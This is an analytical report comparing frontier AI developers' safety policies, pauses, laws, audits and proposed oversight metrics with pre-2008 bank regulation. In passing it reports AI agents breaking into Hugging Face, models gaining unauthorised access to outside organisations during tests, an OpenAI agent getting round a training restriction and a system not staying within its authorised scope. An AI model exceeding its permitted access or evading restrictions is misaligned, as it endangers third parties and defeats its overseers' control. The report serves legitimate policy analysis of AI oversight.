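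Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 as a set of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were late. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

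Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and separately lists what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

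Anthropic gave competition as its main reason. It argued that the danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. Charles Prince made a similar argument about buyout lending when he told the Commission that no single bank could credibly pull out, but he was describing a market in which his rivals were already lending on poor terms, whereas Anthropic changed its rule in anticipation.

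The argument that a lone pause makes the world less safe also assumes that the company that pauses is safer than the ones that carry on, or makes them safer by competing with them. Anthropic believes both about itself but did not defend the assumption at length, and any of its rivals might believe the same about themselves. In Gan's model, where all labs are equally careful, one lab that slows down alone still brings 27 percent of the improvement that a common rule would.

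In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons, which have little to do with rivals. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to measure the risk, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards also seemed out of reach for one company, since a report by the research organisation RAND had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

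Anthropic withdrew from its promise before writing the most demanding part, since it had left the higher safety levels largely undefined. It said it could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Lehman did something similar to loosening the definitions when it ended its breaches by raising the limit. Anthropic behaved better by announcing its change openly, but the change left it just as free to go ahead.

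In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger critical of the AI companies, was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited the old policy with better safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but thought Anthropic was now basically giving up on hard commitments.

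Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. It promises no delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is when a promise to delay would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

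### Four more revisions

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times by 8 July, the date of version 3.4. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, though it described this as mostly a clarification. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

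Anthropic at first promised to show its complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July, it has had to show them to at least 200 people, while the rest see a lightly edited version. The company said some of the material had become too sensitive for a company growing so quickly. As a result, fewer insiders can check its reasoning against everything it knows.

The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated research, on which the promises to delay depend. In February, Anthropic's working definition was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In July, Anthropic decided that a model would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. For example, if the easy discoveries had run out, human researchers working alone might have slowed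 to half their old pace. AI tools that restored the old pace would have doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed. It reasoned that in such a case the trend may continue instead of accelerating.

That is a defensible reading of what the threshold is for, and Anthropic admits that the idea has been hard to define. But the company whose products are approaching the threshold also decides where it is, which makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Outsiders had the same difficulty with banks' models, although the German central bank could at least compare the banks' estimates with later defaults.

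### Stopping work after something went wrong

OpenAI understood the danger of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 only afterwards. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not grasp the wider significance until an audit in July. There is no public sign that anybody at OpenAI overruled a warning. The engineers misread a clue, as Federal Reserve officials did in 2007 when they treated two failing Bear Stearns funds as a special case. A scientific panel created by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could stay in control of more capable systems.

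After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning a mistake in setting up the tests, and not a sign that the models had bad aims. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of charges against the company reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

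On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that prepares its systems for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold, and so were many projects involving Astra, the system it was about to launch, until they met a tougher security standard. The announcement followed the break-in and a finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, but OpenAI said it was not simply reacting to the break-in. It released Astra on 3 September.

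Most accounts of other stoppages come from news agencies or the companies themselves. In a post of 31 August, Anthropic described halting outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent again got round a restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer system, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

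These decisions count against the claim that competition always overrides caution. OpenAI had planned a release date for GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelving it presumably cost the company money while its rivals carried on. Google announced its next leading system, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's pause. OpenAI's decision fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company holds back once the hazard is high enough to threaten its own profits.

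But in nearly every case the company stopped after it had caught a system misbehaving or seen an alarming test result. The more careful banks of 2006 began cutting their mortgage holdings up to a year before doing so became expensive. A company that waits for trouble has to notice it, and OpenAI took about two months to do so in the Hugging Face case.

In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. His position would be reasonable if companies reliably held back dangerous products by themselves. But one delay at one company is weak evidence that they do, and Meta decided for itself what counted as a concern.

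### The call to pace the frontier

By early September, some of the people building AI systems were asking for someone to restrain them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models responsibly at top speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed, supported him. He said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

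Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case at length on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons why his view had hardened. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

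He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give permanent, employee-like access to outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

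Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because the systems of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about how later ones might go wrong. He argued that current systems are informative, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's results also depend on the assumption that time makes AI safer, for which Amodei has given a plausible reason but no measurement.

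Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said pacing had been a primary topic of discussion inside his company in recent weeks, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction and wanted more work on the details. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about the danger that most worried Amodei, since no customer was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

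The two governments that could have enforced a slowdown were unwilling. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said days before the essay appeared that "the Chinese won't pause". Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown afterwards on the ground that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

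### Whom a slowdown would protect

The domestic version of the newspaper's charge is that a slowdown benefits the companies already in the lead. Alberto notes that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the three-firm example, a binding rule made every firm better off, so a company may sincerely want such a rule and also profit from it.

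Whether a slowdown would keep newcomers out depends on its form. A limit on only the most capable systems would let companies behind the frontier catch up with the leaders. Expensive requirements for every developer would favor the leaders, since OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for them more easily than a small company can. Germany's large banks gained a similar advantage from internal models, which small banks could not afford to build. Amodei's evaluators would mostly burden the leaders, but his proposals on China, which include restrictions on exports of advanced chips, are openly meant to preserve a lead.

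Lobbying is better evidence of a company's motives than its essays are. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have long said one thing and paid their lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Mowshowitz reprints a list of charges against Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. The list includes the February policy, about $500 billion of deals for computing power, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would have overridden important parts of state law.

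Amodei answered by listing choices that had hurt his company: its support for a California safety law, strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos system, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepted that these choices had hurt Anthropic but thought that other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

The computing deals may matter more than any statement of intent. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing, whatever its executives think about how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's bills do not fall due overnight, as Bear Stearns's did, but during a long pause it would still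 be paying for computers it had promised not to use fully.

### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He conceded that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' standards but also speeds up the field.

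In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he thinks Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would find out if it could not. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant country joined, since fear of China would then be no reason to object. He reported that the promise to give evaluators employee-like access had not been fully kept, because the companies were protecting their commercial secrets.

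On its own, Anthropic planned to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve future ones, and it delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

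The 14-day waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended in the same essay. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the old one, and the next model arrives 90 days later, a company that doesn't wait gets the equivalent of 108 days of work at the old speed. A 14-day wait reduces this to about 105 days, a 60-day wait to 96, and a 90-day wait to 90. The current rule therefore removes less than a sixth of the gain in this example. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and he said the period might grow.

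Postponing the training run is the more impressive decision, because Anthropic did it without a fresh incident to force it and in the same month that it listed its shares. The shares had fallen below their $83 issue price the week before Anthropic announced the delay, and were up about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not abandon a company that said it was slowing down, whereas a bank's overnight lenders might have.

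In November METR, which had agreed in October to assess Anthropic independently, published findings that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the figure in the February definition of automated research, but since the July revision a comparison with a world without AI cannot settle whether research counts as automated. Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, still condemned the company for racing towards AI that improves itself.

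### Beside the banks' files

The AI developers' written rules are the closest match with banking. Two leading developers have made their caution depend partly on what their rivals do. Lehman similarly stopped applying its cap on single deals because it was losing profitable business, though it did not announce the change. Insiders at the AI companies also describe a race more plainly than Prince did. However, the same companies held back valuable products in 2026, sometimes while their competitors went ahead.

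The AI record has no equivalent of James Vanasek or Richard Bowen, risk officers who objected to particular loans and whose banks went ahead anyway. Coxon objected to the overall direction of two companies, and Pachocki, who shares much of his worry, is a senior executive. AI companies may seldom overrule their safety staff, or outsiders may not have seen the cases. No investigator has had powers over a frontier developer like those Anton Valukas had over Lehman.

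Public information probably makes AI companies look more cautious than they are, because a company tends to announce a pause but has no reason to announce that it rejected a request for one. If safety staff asked for ten delays and executives granted one, outsiders would hear about the one. The evidence on banks has the opposite bias, because investigators mostly opened the files of firms that had collapsed. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem when discussing Anthropic's own risk reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

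Some of the missing documents should exist. Anthropic's policy requires it to investigate staff reports of possible breaches and to update its board on them every quarter. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations before the company's leaders decide, so comparing the recommendations with the decisions would show how often the leaders went against the advice. Neither company has published such a comparison.

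## AI rules, auditors and tools copied from bank regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published a comparison of what their safety staff recommended and what their leaders decided. A bank examiner could ask a bank for such a comparison, but no US official has a standing right to read an AI developer's files. Legislators have mostly required developers to write and publish their own safety rules and report accidents. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would work with outside auditors. Under nearly all of these arrangements, the developer still measures its own risk.

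### Who tests, who sees the results and who can stop a release

The European Union has given its officials the strongest powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". These developers must test their models, partly by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Officials presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that many language models exceed this threshold.

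A code of practice from July 2025 sets out the details, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and normally bring in outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests. They choose the evaluators, and may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anybody qualified. Companies don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

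California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Developers of very large models with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from systems they use only internally. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, while the European maximum for a company with worldwide revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

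New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can collect information and publish reports, but it cannot block a model's release the way a bank supervisor can block a dividend.

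In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: the company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The government doesn't appoint the auditor or prescribe a testing method. The signatories will meet to agree on standards and accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

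On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring the auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. Before 2008, the SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks at least let officials see the banks' figures and set capital requirements, but the SEC's chairman still judged it a failure.

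| Arrangement | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who outside the company can stop a release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The developer, usually with evaluators it chooses; the Commission may also test | The AI Office | The Commission, by restricting or withdrawing a model | In force, with enforcement since August |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The public and a state office, in summary | No official | In force |
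| New York RAISE Act | The developer | The public and a state office, in summary | No official | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The developer and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | No official | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have the expertise to test leading AI models but little authority. Companies let them examine models, often before release, but neither body can demand access to a model or delay its launch. Pranav Mehta, a researcher at the AI safety programme MATS, writes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that CAISI also cannot require companies to report incidents. According to Mehta, the US government shifted CAISI's focus towards standards and innovation in 2025, and CAISI now concentrates on demonstrable cyber, biological and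 chemical risks.

Letting each company write the rules it must follow is a defensible way to begin. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, which are easy to enforce but soon go out of date, with broad principles, which last longer but leave more to judgment. It recommends starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to invent safety methods. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely watch how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build expertise. Britain's FSA also preferred principles to detailed rules before 2008, but it supervised Northern Rock too thinly for that approach to work. American governments currently have principles for AI but little of the close oversight the paper recommends.

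The laws also regulate one model at a time, whereas a financial crisis spreads between firms. Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act defines systemic risk in a way that contradicts decades of research on finance. The Act classifies a model as a systemic risk mainly because it is among the most capable. A smaller model that hundreds of hospitals and lenders depend on may escape the extra duties, although a single fault in it would affect all of them at once. Different models can also fail together if their developers trained them on similar data. The EU's law on large online platforms uses a threshold based on reach, 45 million users a month, which is closer to what worries bank regulators.

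### Auditing the whole company

Private auditors might be able to see inside the companies if officials cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using deep and secure access to private information. The auditors would examine the whole company, including the systems it uses internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. Such an audit could reveal how often executives overrule their safety staff.

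Their proposal includes four assurance levels, so that readers would know how much an audit can prove. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions about one system. At level 2, auditors see more private information and more of the company. At level 4, they could rule out any important deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leaders, and say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The levels would improve on the AAA rating, because investors couldn't tell from that rating how much the agency had checked.

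How to pay auditors is harder to settle. Credit ratings before 2008 and company accounts have both suffered when those being assessed paid the assessor. Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's accounts before its collapse in 2001, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from other work for it. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose such financial ties, standardise their contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable one, and require a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer. They say other ways of paying auditors need urgent study.

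*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Those companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so none can withhold its share in protest. Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI systems and could get more work if governments adopted the plan. These contributors also know better than most people what evaluators currently miss.

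### The embedded evaluators

The companies already use outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's use of independent evaluations before release to GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and laboratory planning. These tests cover models, but in September Amodei and Altman pledged to let evaluators examine their companies.

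Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators began on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the evidence about its safety work is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders will see it and publish their conclusions instead. Six employees of the evaluator METR received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stay off limits.

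Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what it had to remove. METR had less freedom when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI's staff had to approve its post before publication. It also had less freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which several developers shared their most capable internal models but decided which private information METR could disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

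METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has set up three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report at that level. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without approval, subject to redactions, but receive less information than METR. Another partner is Accenture, a consulting firm that formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help companies adopt its Claude models. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic is in tension with that standard, much as Andersen's consulting was with its audits. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from the developers it evaluates.

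UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank inspectors. The security consultant Jacob Krell thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people reading everything an AI laboratory produces will spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic also chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement, whereas banks don't choose their individual examiners. But Countrywide and other American lenders did choose their regulator, and Washington Mutual's resident examiners found hundreds of problems to no effect.

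OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as keeping its promise under the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI has redefined a commitment while appearing to meet it, which is a milder version of what Lehman did with its risk limit.

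### Basel rules for AI laboratories

Auditors report on one company at a time. After 2008, bank regulators added macro-prudential rules, which address dangers that build up across many banks. Mehta proposes a set of these rules for AI. They would apply to the systems that developers use internally. He considers these systems among the least governed, partly because European rules mostly cover models that companies intend to sell.

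Mehta's proposal has two parts. In the first, developers, researchers and government testers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and signs of misaligned behaviour to a government coordinator. The coordinator passes the reports to groups of specialists who have already agreed on what to do, such as cutting off a network. The second part calculates how strict an AI system's safeguards must be, much as the Basel rules set how much capital a bank must hold. It uses three metrics, which Mehta illustrates with a hypothetical research agent called Model X.

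Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned system could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used in training. A is the system's autonomy and R is its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It has broad access to software tools, so A is about 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes code into a pipeline that feeds other systems, so R is about 0.15. Multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

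The developer in the example has disclosed only part of what the system can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which raise the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵. His strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the developer's incomplete disclosure pushes Model X into it. This rule reverses the incentive under Basel II, where a bank that knew more about its loans than its supervisor did could profit from a low estimate.

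Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures the time experts have spent trying to break the system. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the developer or has limited access.

| Tester of Model X | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team, full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor, may retrain the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
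| National institute, may only send requests | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 short. Fully independent testers with complete access could close that gap in 412 hours, while the developer's own team would need 1,373, which gives the developer a reason to let outsiders in. But the developer's team could also meet the full requirement alone in about 3,330 hours, or two people working for most of a year, so the minimum needs a separate rule on outside testing. Mehta does require an independent evaluation of Model X before anyone reconsiders its tier, and he wants to discount hours that repeat earlier tests.

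The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a system behaves safely under attack and in long or unfamiliar tasks. Model X refuses bad requests reliably in simple tests but less so in long tasks, so it scores 0.62 against a minimum of 0.75. It fails on both testing and robustness, so the developer must stop it from writing to the code pipeline until an independent audit, restrict its network access, and give it no new users or tools. These thresholds are illustrative, and Mehta would set the real ones after a trial.

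Cutting Model X off from the pipeline makes a loss less likely or smaller, but unlike a bank's capital, it does not absorb a loss after it happens. The scheme includes nothing to cover the damage if a safeguard fails.

### From banks to laboratories

Mehta matches six features of post-crisis regulation with AI equivalents. He groups them all under Basel III, the agreement that followed the crisis, though some, such as plans for winding up a failed bank, come from other reforms of the same period.

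| Bank rule | What it does for banks | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Riskier assets need more capital | Riskier systems need more testing, more audits and tighter controls |
| Tier for systemically important banks | Banks whose failure would hurt many others face the strictest rules | The most important laboratories and computing providers face the strictest rules, and small projects face little paperwork |
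| Counter-cyclical buffer | Banks build up extra capital during a credit boom | Controls tighten when capability surges and relax when progress slows |
| Public disclosure | Banks publish their risks in a standard form | Laboratories publish their computing use, test results and number of incidents |
| Living wills | Banks plan in advance how to close down safely | Laboratories plan in advance how to shut down or retire a dangerous model |
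| Technical staff at central banks | Officials can check banks' figures | Officials with machine-learning expertise can check laboratories' claims |

He finds partial precedents for most of these, including European disclosure law and the testing institutes' technical staff. He finds none for the counter-cyclical buffer, the proposal that most directly addresses racing.

In banking, the usual guide for setting the countercyclical capital buffer is the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, the buffer starts when the gap exceeds 2 percentage points and rises steadily to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. A gap of 6 points suggests a buffer of 1.25 percent. Regulators may depart from the guide but should explain why. The buffer makes lending more expensive for every bank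 at once, so no bank loses business to its rivals by being careful.

Mehta's equivalent of the gap is a Capability Surge Index. It tracks how quickly the total ECAR of the most important laboratories is rising, along with results on standard tests and systems that cross thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It would be measured over a few weeks to a few quarters, because AI moves much faster than lending. If a single test showed a sudden jump in danger, officials could tighten controls immediately. He argues that a rule that visibly loosens in quiet periods is more likely to survive a change of government than one that only gets stricter. Such a rule would also be harder to plan a release around than a fixed threshold.

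Mehta's index measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, so the industry's total can fall as the danger grows. Suppose three laboratories have identical systems, each with A equal to 1, and one of them doubles its system's autonomy. Its own score stays at 1, the other two fall to one half, and the total drops by a third. Growth in computing power and the other inputs might still reveal the surge. A fixed scale would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to keep it up to date, which the supervisors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed to do with their stress test.

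Regulators also have to be willing to turn the buffer on. The Federal Reserve gained the power to do so after the crisis but kept the buffer at zero through the long expansion of the 2010s. Congress also created a council to identify dangerous financial companies outside banking. The council named four, and by the end of 2018 none was still on its list. Mehta cites the council's changing rules as a sign that even mature systems depend on politics.

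His strongest argument for a coordinator is that no single laboratory can see a danger shared by several. A method of getting round safeguards that works on one company's system may work on its competitors' too, since they use similar designs, cloud providers and testing tools. If the same method succeeded at two laboratories within a set period, the coordinator would alert the rest. Before 2008 no regulator knew who owed what to whom in derivatives, and the connections between AI companies are no better mapped. The events of July 2026 show the value of sharing, since Anthropic searched its own records and found break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed one. But the scheme depends on laboratories recognising and reporting incidents, and OpenAI's engineers did not at first understand what they had seen.

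### Defences against gaming, and the limits Mehta admits

Laboratories would have a strong incentive to lower their scores without reducing the danger, as banks did with their models. Mehta's main defence is a standard table for assigning A and R, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. The table would work like the output floor. A laboratory would publish both its own estimate and the standard one, so anyone could see a large gap. Outsiders could also audit the figures and impose penalties for serious misreporting. Too little testing or a poor robustness score would raise the requirement independently, so a low ECAR alone would not guarantee a low requirement.

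Publishing two estimates would help even if nobody knew which was right, because a suspicious gap between them would be visible before any damage. The German central bank, by contrast, discovered that banks' estimates were too low by comparing them with later defaults. But an authority has to keep this defence in place, and the United States and the European Union are now removing or reconsidering the output floor that Mehta takes as his model.

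He also names several places where the comparison with banking breaks down. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its owners' money, so an auditor can notice when something is missing. There is no equivalent total for checking the capabilities of a laboratory's AI systems. Markets also don't put a price on the risk from AI. Worried lenders charge a bank more or stop lending to it, as happened to Bear Stearns. Some AI companies have publicly traded shares, but the price mostly reflects expected profits, and shareholders do not pay for most of the harm that a dangerous system might do to strangers. Even in finance, this pressure from lenders came late, since they were content with the big banks until 2007.

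Bank regulation is also a limited model for AI because bank supervisors have years to respond to a credit boom, while AI may change substantially within weeks or quarters. AI has no equivalent of the central bank that lends in a panic, so its safeguards have to work before a crisis.

### A supervisor who can say stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing a supervisor inside each laboratory, whereas Mehta relies on measurement. Participating laboratories would all pay into a common fund, so none could punish its own supervisor by withholding money. Concerns would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

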